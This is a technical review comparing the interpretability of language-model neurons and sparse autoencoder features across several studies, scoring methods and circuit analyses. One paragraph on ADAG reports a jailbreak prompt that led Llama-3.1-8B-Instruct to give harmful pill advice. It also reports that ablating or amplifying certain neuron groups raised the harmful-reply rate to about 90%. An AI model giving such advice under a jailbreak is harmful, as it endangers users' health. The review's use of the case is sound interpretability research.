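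Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any automatic score. One of them rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The rubric covered how confident the rater was in a hypothesis, how well the activations and the unit's effects on the output each fitted it, and how specific it was. To avoid judging units by their top examples alone, the team split each unit's range from zero to its maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from them. The rater scored the intervals separately, 412 in total from 162 units.

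The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considers anything above 8 quite interpretable. Stronger intervals fitted the hypothesis better than weaker ones. The gap between neurons and features is the largest in any of the six works, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author, and from a single-layer model.

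Equal intervals also give strong activations more weight than they have in ordinary text. Suppose each interval contains half as many activations as the one below it. The lowest interval then holds half of all activations and the highest about 0.05%, but each supplies about 9% of the examples. Paulo and colleagues later sampled by tenths of the activations, which puts far more weight on weak ones.

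For the automatic test, Anthropic's Claude wrote a description of each unit and then predicted its activations on 60 nine-token examples. Half came from across the intervals and the rest were random. The score was the Spearman (rank) correlation between the true and predicted activations. Features scored significantly higher than neurons.

Ranks remove one of the distortions that affect the ordinary correlation. Suppose that a description states exactly where a unit fires but not how strongly, and that the unit is active on a share p of the test tokens, with all its active values different. If the lowest rank is 0 and the highest 1, the tied zeros have an average rank of (1 − p)/2 and the active tokens an average rank of 1 − p/2, a difference of ½ whatever p is. The variance of the ranks is p(1 − p)/4 between the two groups and p³/12 within the active one. The highest possible score for an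 on-or-off prediction is therefore

ρ = 1 / √( 1 + p² / (3(1 − p)) )

A description that said exactly when a unit fires could score 0.998 if the unit fires on a tenth of the tokens (p = 0.1), 0.93 for p = 0.5 and 0.52 for p = 0.9. The spread of the active values no longer matters, and density matters little until a unit fires on well over half of the tokens. Density alone is therefore unlikely to explain a low score in this test.

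Bricken and colleagues' last test scored descriptions by how well they predicted a unit's effect on the next token, rather than its activations. They gave Claude the description of a unit and a possible next token, and asked whether the unit should make that token more likely. Half the tokens were those the unit promotes most and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. The SAE's training uses the layer's activations but no information about their later effects, so the sparsity penalty can't have produced this result directly. It could have done so in a test based on how cleanly a unit switches on and off.

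### A production model and two different sites

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved the comparison to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used an SAE with about one million features, trained on the residual stream halfway through the model, and compared 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote the descriptions and predicted activations on new texts, following the procedure of Bricken and colleagues. The features scored significantly higher on average.

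The researchers themselves also looked through 50 random features and 50 random neurons. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and seemed much less interpretable than the features.

A third test measured specificity. Claude 3 Opus read a unit's description and texts on which the unit fired, then graded the fit from 0, for a description with no relevance to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies the active words. Features got higher grades than neurons from the layer just before the SAE's site. Even a good feature usually gets lower grades on texts where it fires weakly. For example, one feature fires strongly almost only on the Golden Gate Bridge, but fires weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions too. Because the test uses only texts on which the unit fires, it can't detect whether a description also fits many texts on which the unit doesn't fire. Templeton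 and colleagues acknowledge that they found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires on texts that match its description.

The features came from the residual stream, but the neurons came from the MLPs. An SAE trained on the residual stream could simply recover single neurons from earlier layers, so Templeton and colleagues correlated a random set of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Bricken and colleagues had found the same in their small model, where the neuron closest to a Hebrew text feature had a correlation of only 0.1. The features in both studies were therefore mostly not cleaner copies of neurons.

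The difference in site probably does not explain why features scored higher than neurons, because other teams found that features from different sites score about the same. But 100 units of each kind are too few to show whether features score higher at every depth, and in Pythia-70M their lead did change with depth.

### Features against neurons with a threshold

Of the six teams, only Paulo and colleagues scored neurons after keeping just the most active ones on each token. They used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to write and score all the descriptions. The table gives the median scores, with the interquartile range across units in brackets.

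| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random description | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Untrained, random SAE | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
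| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 residual-stream features | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP-output features | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |

In Gemma, the larger dictionary scores higher than the top 32 neurons by 0.14 on fuzzing and 0.15 on detection. The smaller dictionary scores higher by 0.11 on both, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best dictionary. Neurons and features still overlap. The best quarter of neurons score at least 0.70 on fuzzing, which is better than the worst quarter of features in the larger dictionary.

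In Llama, the middle halves of the neuron and feature scores don't overlap. On fuzzing, the top 32 neurons in Gemma improve on the score of a random description by 44% as much as the larger dictionary's features do. In Llama, they improve on it by only 14% as much as the MLP-output features do, and their median score is no better than that of an untrained SAE in the same table. The Llama result is surprising because Choi and colleagues wrote high-scoring descriptions for neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The pipeline's handling of polarity may have lowered the neurons' scores, since ranking by absolute activation would mix positive and negative activations, and ranking by signed value would cover only the positive ones.

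Differences in density may also contribute to the gap on detection, which is lenient towards broad descriptions of rare units. If a unit fires on a share p of excerpts and its description matches c times as many, including all of those, the earlier formula for balanced accuracy becomes

1 − (c − 1)p / (2(1 − p))

If activations were scattered at random, a neuron in a layer of 14,336 with 32 active on each token would fire in about 7% of 32-token excerpts. A feature from a dictionary of 131,072 with 50 active on each token would fire in about 1.2%. For c = 2, the neuron scores 0.96 and the feature 0.99, a small difference compared with those in the table. For c = 5, they score 0.85 and 0.98, a difference nearly as large as the one in Gemma. Density could therefore explain much of the gap only if the descriptions were far too broad.

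Moving from the top 256 neurons to the top 32 raised detection scores by only 0.02 in Gemma and not at all in Llama, which suggests that density isn't the main reason neurons score low. If it were, scores should have risen a great deal, because the top 256 would fire in as many as 44% of excerpts and, for c = 2, would score only 0.61. This check is rough, since activations cluster in real text and the true shares of excerpts are therefore smaller than these estimates.

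### Features and neurons for factual knowledge

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons and features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using public SAEs and a dataset of short, incomplete factual statements such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is", where the answer is "Russian". They wanted to know which kind of unit is better for studying how a model stores facts, so instead of a random sample, they scored the units that a fact activates or depends on.

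Their interpretability score is a scaled-down version of OpenAI's simulation score. For each unit, they ran 20 sentences through the model and showed the three with the highest activations to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote a description. GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict the unit's activation on six new sentences, three with high activation and three random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on these six sentences, so it is very noisy for a single unit. Even if the predictions were unrelated to the activations, the scores of individual units would have a standard deviation of about 0.45. Averages over many units are much more reliable.

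Features trained on the residual stream after the MLP and features trained on MLP activations both scored about 0.6, and those trained after the attention block scored about 0.5. The residual-stream score was roughly four times the neurons' average, so neurons averaged about 0.15. Residual-stream features scored 1.3 standard deviations higher than neurons. They differed from MLP features by only 0.1 standard deviations, scoring higher in the smaller model and lower in the larger one. This is good evidence that it matters little where in the model the features are trained, at least for sentences of this kind.

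The main weakness of the comparison is how Chen and colleagues chose the units. They kept every feature whose activation was more than 30% of the highest feature activation for that input:

fᵢ > 0.3 × maxⱼ fⱼ

They chose neurons by attribution, which estimates how much a neuron contributes to the correct answer. Write w for the neuron's activation on the sentence, w₀ for its activation on a baseline input, and F for the probability of the correct answer. Then

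attribution = (w − w₀) ∫₀¹ F′(w₀ + α(w − w₀)) dα

where F′ is the rate at which F changes with the neuron's activation. The integral adds up these rates as the activation moves from its baseline to its actual value. A neuron can have a high attribution with only a moderate activation, if the answer is sensitive to it. The features were therefore units that respond strongly to the sentence, and the neurons were units that matter for the answer. A score based on predicting activations from the input suits the features better.

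A second analysis partly answers this concern. Chen and colleagues ranked units and scored them one at a time on 1,000 sampled facts. The most active neurons scored below 0.4, while the most active features scored up to about 0.7. Scores fell to around zero by the fiftieth unit. Scoring units individually also addresses another problem they point out, that a fact can activate 20 or more neurons but fewer features, so an average over all selected neurons includes more marginal ones.

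The narrow dataset may favor neurons in one respect, because it can hide some of what they respond to. If a neuron responds both to facts about languages and to fragments of computer code, these sentences would show only its response to the facts.

Chen and colleagues also removed units and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, as a share of its original value. Removing the selected residual-stream features lowered it by about 85%, 1.9 times as much as removing the selected neurons. Removing only the most active feature lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as removing a single neuron. These numbers overstate the effect of removing features, because the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction after removing the feature. Errors in the reconstruction therefore cause some of the fall, and setting a neuron to zero doesn't introduce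 these errors. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem in their own removal experiments by adding the reconstruction error back.

### What each study held fixed

Each of the six studies used the same explainer and scorer for neurons and sparse features, but the studies matched other parts of the comparison less consistently.

| Study | Same site | Choice of units | Density of neurons and features | Test texts |
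|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, MLP | Yes | First in each list | Tried a threshold on neurons | 5 top, 5 random |
| Cunningham and colleagues, residual stream | Yes, but coordinates, not neurons | 150 of each, rare features skipped | Not matched | 5 top, 5 random |
| Cunningham and colleagues, MLP | Yes | Rare features skipped | Not matched | 5 top, 5 random |
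| Bricken and colleagues | Yes | Rare features left out | Not matched | Half across the range, half random |
| Templeton and colleagues | No | 100 of each at random | Not matched | As in Bricken and colleagues |
| Paulo and colleagues | No | Features need enough activating texts | Closer, with top-k neurons | 100 across the range, 100 non-activating |
| Chen and colleagues | For MLP features only | Features by activation, neurons by attribution | Not matched | 3 high, 3 random |

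### Does a shared pipeline favour features?

Even when neurons and features go through the same pipeline, it can suit one of them better, for instance because researchers tuned it on that kind of unit. This problem applies most clearly to Paulo and colleagues, who tuned their pipeline on SAE features.

The concern that the prompts favor features applies much less to the 2023 work. OpenAI designed its pipeline for neurons, and both the blog post and Cunningham and colleagues reused it with few changes. If the prompts favored either kind of unit, it should have been neurons. Features still scored higher than true neurons in the MLP of Pythia-70M.

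Even without tuning, a scoring method such as ordinary correlation or detection can also favour sparse units. Cunningham and colleagues found a weak correlation, of about 0.2, between a direction's score and how far its activations skew towards rare high values. This could reflect a bias in the scoring, but directions with clear meanings may also tend to have activations skewed in this way.

The reply to the objection is that features score higher than neurons on seven measures: ordinary and rank correlations, human ratings, guesses about promoted tokens, specificity grades, fuzzing and detection. These measures don't all have the same bias, because rank correlation is nearly unaffected by density below about one half, and the guesses about promoted tokens don't involve the density of the test texts. Those guesses are the hardest result to explain as an effect of sparsity, though they come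 from a one-layer model.

However, the seven measures are not independent confirmations. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues are largely the same team at Anthropic, which Cunningham had joined by the time of the Templeton study. Most of the measures also start from the same kind of exemplars and score descriptions partly on how well they explain a neuron's weak activations. If those activations don't matter to the model's computation, nearly every comparison underrated the interpretability of neurons for the same reason, and adding another scorer would not reveal the bias.

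Features do not always score higher than neurons. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, they scored barely higher. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test, neurons scored about the same as transcoder features on top-activating texts. Puri and colleagues, who tested partly on texts written from the descriptions, even found features harder to describe well than neurons.

On balance, the matched comparisons suggest that features score higher than neurons when a general-purpose explainer describes each unit and the test covers a wide range of activations. The size of the lead is unclear because the reported gaps (a ratio of four between two correlations, 16 percentage points on guessed tokens and 0.14 on fuzzing) measure different quantities. Even within Paulo and colleagues' single pipeline, the lead on detection was 0.15 in Gemma and at least 0.26 in Llama. None of the six teams trained an explainer on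 neurons or kept the best of many descriptions for each one, so their scores measure how well ordinary descriptions fit neurons, but not how well the best descriptions would.

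## The claim that well-described neurons match sparse features

The six matched comparisons judged neurons by ordinary descriptions, and Choi and colleagues' descriptions score far higher. Choi and colleagues don't claim that well-described neurons are as easy to understand as SAE features, though readers might infer this from the scores.

### What Transluce claimed

Choi and colleagues write that their descriptions "have similar quality to a human expert on automated metrics", and that their scores are much higher than OpenAI's from 2023. Within a layer, OpenAI's scores mostly clustered near 0, while theirs cluster near or above 0.5. Both claims compare one set of neuron descriptions with another.

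Choi and colleagues make a practical case for neurons over SAEs. They found good neuron descriptions useful for understanding a model, "without the computational overhead of training SAEs". Their evidence comes from pilot experiments in which users searched for neurons by description through an interface, then raised or lowered the neurons' activations. The users found previously unknown spurious correlations behind known failures of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiments don't show whether the same users would have found more with SAE features, and Choi and colleagues leave open which components are best for tasks such as debugging.

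They also suggest that a neuron's mixed meanings could be informative. If superposition makes a "bible" neuron fire on texts unrelated to the Bible, the neuron may show where two concepts interfere and cause an error. An SAE that separated the two concepts might hide that interference.

Choi and colleagues scored no SAE features. None of the six matched comparisons used their explainer or simulator, and Transluce's later work on circuits applies them only to neurons. The claim that neurons have caught up therefore still needs a test that scores SAE features with the same explainer and simulator.

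### Where the argument breaks

The argument is that neurons and features are equally interpretable because neuron scores rose from about 0.15 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024, which is about what SAE features score in other studies.

Neuron scores did rise, although the model, the test texts and the simulator changed along with the explainer. Whether sparse features score about the same depends on which feature study one picks. Chen and colleagues' features had simulation scores of about 0.6, which would suggest a tie with the neurons' 0.61. Paulo and colleagues' features had a median of 0.29, which would put neurons far ahead. But neurons averaged about 0.15 in Chen and colleagues' own pipeline, a result one has to ignore to treat their feature score as evidence of a tie.

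A little algebra shows what is missing. Let N and F be the average scores of neurons and features, and let "new" stand for Transluce's pipeline and "old" for the pipeline that scored the features. Then

N_new − F_old = (N_new − F_new) + (F_new − F_old)

The difference between the published averages for neurons and features is the sum of two parts. The first is the difference between neurons and features within Transluce's pipeline, which is what the claim is about. The second is how much features would gain from being described with that pipeline, which is unknown. If the published averages are equal, neurons trail features within the pipeline by exactly this gain. Features that start at 0.6 could gain up to 0.4, but they could also score lower, because the simulator was trained only on neurons.

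The test texts in Transluce's pipeline are mostly top-activating ones, so even a true tie between neurons and features would show only that descriptions predict their strong activations equally well. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results with transcoder features suggest that descriptions could still predict neurons less well across the full range of activations. The claim is therefore more plausible for a neuron's strongest activations than for the neuron as a whole.

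### What earlier gaps can still tell us

A more modest claim avoids most of these problems. The earlier comparisons used explainers that may have been particularly weak on neurons, so the size of the gap today is unknown. If "old" now stands for one of the matched comparisons,

F_new − N_new = (F_old − N_old) + (features' gain) − (neurons' gain)

In Chen and colleagues' study, features led neurons by about 0.45. If Transluce's methods raised that study's neuron scores by 0.46, the difference between the 2023 and 2024 averages, the lead would disappear unless feature scores rose too. If features gained as much as neurons, the lead would not change. The limited evidence on how much features would gain is mixed. Choosing the best of three descriptions added less than two percentage points to Parkhamchuk and Payne's feature scores, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that evidence about a unit's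 output helped features much more than neurons.

Weak explainers can't account for every earlier gap between neurons and sparse features, because some comparisons didn't use an explainer. When Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. judged units by eye, they also found neurons much harder to interpret than features. A better explainer wouldn't change those judgments, though they cover only two models and a small number of units.

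Transluce's human expert described 100 random neurons well enough for an average simulation score of 0.55, but saw only top-activating texts. Bricken and colleagues' rater saw examples from the whole activation range, so the two results may not conflict. The comparison isn't a clean test because the models also differ, but it fits the idea that many neurons are easy to describe only where they fire strongly.

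The modest claim is therefore right that the current size of the gap is unknown, but it gives much less reason to think there is no gap.

### A parallel case in circuits

In research on circuits, for example, the gap between neurons and sparse features shrank when researchers improved the method for both. A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Transluce and Stanford, claims that "MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs", meaning that a circuit made of neurons can be as small as one made of SAE features and reproduce the behaviour equally well.

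Arora and colleagues' main test uses subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The outcome, m, is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Each sentence has a counterpart that switches the subject between singular and plural. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 such pairs to choose the units with the greatest influence on m, and 40 others to test the resulting circuit.

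To test a circuit C, they hold every unit outside it at its average activation and see how much of the outcome survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the outcome in the intact model, and m(∅) is the outcome when all the units are held at their averages. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone can reproduce the behaviour. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units held at their averages and the rest of the model intact, so its ideal value is 0. Suppose m(M) is 4 and m(∅) is 0. If the outcome is 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.4 with only the rest of the model intact, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

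Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual method. First, they used the MLP's actual neurons, which are the activations before the down-projection. Earlier circuit studies had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, a space with no privileged basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller and closed much of the gap with SAE features.

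### How the second change works

The second change was a better way of estimating each unit's influence. The usual method is integrated gradients, which Chen and colleagues also used to choose their neurons. Here it multiplies the change in a unit's activation between two paired sentences by the average gradient (the rate at which m changes with that activation) at points between the two values. Arora and colleagues averaged over ten points, each of which requires a separate backward pass through the model. The result can be noisy in deep networks.

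RelP, the method they switched to, needs only one backward pass. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model in which the nonlinear parts, including the attention pattern, the normalisation and the MLP nonlinearity, act as fixed multipliers set to their values on the sentence in question. They use the copy only to estimate influence, and do the final test of the circuit on the original model.

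Gated neurons need a correction. With the multiplier s fixed at 1/(1 + e^(−g)), a neuron's activation is

a = s · g · u

where g and u are its two readings of the input. Because both depend linearly on the input x, multiplying each input by its gradient and adding up the results gives

x · ∇a = s(u · g + g · u) = 2a

For g = 4 and u = 3, the activation is 11.8, but the inputs' attributions would add up to 23.6. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever two such terms are multiplied, so that influence doesn't double each time it passes through an MLP.

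With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with SAE features. RelP helped the SAE on the MLP output only slightly and the SAE on the residual stream not at all. Arora and colleagues thus tested the better method on both neurons and SAE features, a comparison missing for Transluce's descriptions, and found that it helped neurons more. They also report similar performance for neurons and SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

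The test favours features by letting the circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single node, which can carry everything the SAE missed at that point. This makes it more impressive that neurons did about as well. However, the result comes from short, formulaic sentences and a single grammatical contrast, and the SAEs were trained at sites other than the MLP's hidden layer.

### Small circuits and readable neurons

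A circuit can be small even if no one can describe its neurons. Suppose that each of 200 neurons responds to plural nouns and also to five unrelated subjects. If those subjects never occur in the agreement sentences, the neurons' responses to them don't affect the circuit's faithfulness, but a description of a neuron's behavior on ordinary text would still have to cover all five.

Chen and colleagues studied neurons that all had a strong estimated influence on a factual answer, but an ordinary explainer's descriptions of them scored only about 0.15 on average.

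Arora and colleagues list, without filtering, the top neurons in the circuit for one type of agreement sentence, in which a phrase such as "near the cars" separates the subject from the verb. Transluce's descriptions did not make the grammatical role of some of these neurons clear, and the researchers had to read the neurons' top texts to find it. For the most influential neuron at the subject noun, the description of its negative polarity begins "direct references to objects or concepts", but the researchers concluded that this side fires on plural subjects in English. Another neuron's description begins "words indicating qualities or categories", but they found that it fires on plural nouns in several languages. Other descriptions in the list do fit the task, including one about third-person plural pronouns such as "they".

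Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to see whether neurons would reveal the same intermediate steps that Lindsey and colleagues had found in another model. Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries whose features can contribute to several later layers. After excluding 12 neurons that were active at many positions in every dataset, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories Lindsey and colleagues reported.

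When the researchers multiplied the activations of one group of neurons at a time, every group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried.

The 23 neurons in the example make up 9% of the circuit and were chosen by hand for their descriptions, so the example can't show how many neurons are describable. Some of the other 91% may also have good descriptions but have been left out because they seemed irrelevant or redundant.

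Researchers who trace circuits with sparse features also leave most of the features out. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) studied 15 hand-annotated circuits made of transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The annotators had grouped an average of 34 features per circuit, roughly 6% of the about 585 features in circuits at the level of detail the paper used. The tasks and cut-offs differ, so the gap between 9% for neurons and 6% for features isn't evidence that neurons are more readable, but it would be unfair to criticize only the neuron work for being selective.

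### Describing groups automatically

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit of hundreds of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Their next paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), removes most of the manual work by grouping neurons that play similar roles and having language models describe each group. ADAG measures a neuron's role by how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons only if they are similar in both respects, which keeps neurons with opposite effects on the answer in separate groups.

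Transluce's trained explainer and simulator handle the input side, and Claude Haiku 4.5 writes and scores the descriptions of effects on the output. To check the descriptions, Arora and colleagues returned to groups that people had picked by hand for the Dallas question and compared a human expert's descriptions with the best of 20 machine-written ones. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and true values for eight groups.

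| What the description predicts | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each input token | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Contribution to each next token | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The higher score for these groups, 0.77 compared with 0.61 for single neurons, does not show that descriptions have improved again. People had already selected the groups because they made sense, and averaging over a group can hide what its individual neurons do. The prompts are also nearly identical questions about state capitals, so a description that only names a recurring word can predict a great deal. As the paper describes the procedure, the explainer and simulator work from the same prompts, whereas Choi and colleagues tested descriptions on new texts.

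The automatic groups have some of the effects their labels suggest. When Arora and colleagues set the group "Dallas Texas" to zero, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect on the top answers. Some labels in the Dallas circuit, such as "Hawaii Hilo", concern other states.

ADAG also shows a limit of describing neurons from short excerpts. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight tokens before a strong activation accounted for it well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the cause lay further back in the text. An explainer that sees only the highlighted words and their immediate surroundings may therefore describe where a neuron fires without identifying why.

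Patel and colleagues took a first step towards comparing neurons and sparse features in annotated circuits. Their pipeline has GPT-5 mini describe each transcoder feature from five texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and then group the descriptions. They tested it on 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given place. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of them. They then ran it on the model's MLP neurons for the same questions, using ADAG to trace the neuron circuits.

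This design uses the same questions and annotation method but different circuit-tracing tools. Finding the intermediate step also requires only one suitable group, so even a tie on that measure would be weak evidence of how well the rest of the neurons or features can be described.

### Reasons for choosing neurons anyway

Researchers can have good reasons to work with neurons even if features are easier to describe. Arora and colleagues object that an SAE's reconstruction leaves an error that nobody can interpret, that one concept can split into several SAE features, and that a feature for a broad concept can fail to fire on cases that a narrower feature has absorbed. They think researchers should learn all they can from neurons before turning to dictionaries, and that papers proposing new dictionary methods should include neurons as a baseline.

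*ADAG* shows neurons being useful in this way. A known jailbreak prompt made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give harmful advice about taking pills in 28% of replies. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups. Setting one group of 13 neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful replies to 88%, although incoherent replies also rose, from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of another group, which responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, raised the rate to 90%. The example shows that neurons can be used to locate the cause of a failure, but it includes no SAE features, which might have worked just as well.

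The money saved by using neurons instead of SAE features depends on the model. Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 on writing and scoring their descriptions, or 4.6 cents per neuron, and needed no SAE. But other teams have trained and released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, so a researcher can use those features without paying for training. The saving is larger for a new model. It is also larger for someone who wants to follow a model through its training, because an SAE trained on one version may need further training before it fits the next.

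## Tests that need no written description, and random baselines

As long as every score depends on a written description, a better explainer might still close the gap between neurons and sparse features. Some tests remove the explainer from the comparison by using no description. If a judge who has seen a few texts that activate a unit can tell such texts from others, the unit follows a pattern the judge can recognise, even if no one has put it into words. Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings and Templeton and colleagues' inspection of neurons and features by eye also needed no machine-written descriptions, but they relied on researchers' opinions of how clear a unit was, while newer tests count right and wrong answers.

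### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, propose two tests that need no written description. In the first, intruder detection, the judge tries to pick out the intruder from five 32-token excerpts. Four excerpts activate the feature, all from the same decile of its activations, and their active tokens are marked. The intruder activates some other feature but not this one. It has about as many marks, placed on random tokens, so the judge can't find it just by looking for an excerpt without marks. A random guess is right 20% of the time. A feature's score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over the ten deciles.

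Paulo and Belrose ran the test on four SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They judged 56 features themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the same features much as the humans did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, although the humans mostly scored higher. On a smaller set, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. The scores still depend on the judge, however. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse, finding the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had the weakest correlation with the human ones (0.64) of the five models tried.

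The second test replaces the judge with an embedding model of 22 million parameters, which turns each excerpt into a vector. It takes a new activating excerpt q⁺ and compares it with a group of activating excerpts e⁺ and a group of non-activating ones e⁻:

Δ₊ = mean cos(q⁺, e⁺) − mean cos(q⁺, e⁻)

Δ₊ is positive if q⁺ is more similar to the activating group. The test does the same for a new non-activating excerpt, with the groups swapped, and combines the results into an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The test is fast, but its scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model captures the whole excerpt and makes little use of the marked tokens.

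Claude's intruder scores correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. For features, then, scores with and without descriptions partly agree, but neither could replace the other.

### Strong and weak activations

Human accuracy rose to 78% for excerpts from the top deciles. Accuracy in the lowest decile was up to 20 points lower than in the highest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lowest decile.

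Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. In this version, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If the feature had a single meaning and were simply on or off, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time when the intruder was a weak excerpt among four of the strongest, so many features do change meaning with strength. When the intruder was a strong excerpt among weak ones, accuracy fell to about 13%, below the 20% expected by chance. This makes sense if weak activations are more varied, because a judge would be least likely to pick a very typical text as the odd one among four loosely related ones.

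### A unit with two meanings can pass

Intruder detection measures something slightly different from having a single meaning. Suppose a neuron has several unrelated meanings, all equally common, and an ideal judge groups the excerpts that share a meaning and guesses among those left over. With two meanings, the four activating excerpts all share one meaning 1/8 of the time and split two and two 3/8 of the time. In both cases the intruder is the only excerpt left over. They split three and one the remaining half of the time, and the judge must then guess between two. The expected accuracy is

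1/8 + 3/8 + ½ · ½ = 0.75

| Equally common meanings | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.29 |

A neuron with two clear meanings could therefore score higher than the average feature did with the human judges. This is reasonable if the question is whether a person can recognise the unit's texts. But a tie between neurons and features on this test wouldn't show that neurons are equally free of mixed meanings.

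### Clues that have nothing to do with meaning

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what an intruder judge responds to. They studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Its input is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in only 20 common kinds, so it is easy to write simple rules that use only the marked residues and test how well they do.

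The position of the marks can reveal the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook centred each window of 33 residues on a peak in activation. When they put the intruder's marks at random positions, a rule that used only the marks found the intruder 80.4% of the time by picking the window with an unmarked centre. When they instead copied a real pattern of marks from another of the feature's own windows, its success rate fell to 20.4%. Paulo and Belrose also put random marks on their intruders, so the same kind of clue could help their judges wherever real marks have a typical position or tend to come in runs.

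The kind of residue under the marks was a more important clue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A rule that compared only which residues had marks did slightly better, at 36.3%. Of the 17 features that passed the test with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked residue was the same as in the other windows, Claude's accuracy fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing. The prompt told Claude to start with the identity of the residues, which probably made this worse. The equivalent in language would be a judge who notices that four excerpts have the same word marked and ignores the context.

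Accuracy also depended on how long Claude's answer could be. On 20 features known to respond to a single amino acid, accuracy was 17% when Claude could write only 16 tokens and 97% when it could write 512. A researcher who saw only the first result might have attributed the low accuracy to the features instead of the token limit.

### What these tests say about neurons

Paulo and Belrose did not test neurons, and neither did Jedryszek and Crook. The closest evidence is Shabalin and Piotrowski's test without descriptions, in which neurons did worse than transcoder features only on texts from the full activation range.

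Applying the intruder test to gated neurons would again require a threshold, because they otherwise have no inactive excerpts to use as intruders. Even with a threshold, when neurons are active much more often than features, sampling by decile would draw a neuron's "strongest" excerpts from a much larger share of tokens than a feature's. If an average neuron is active on 0.22% of tokens and an average feature on 0.04%, as in the earlier example, the neuron's top decile covers 0.022% of tokens, more than half as many as the feature's whole activation range.

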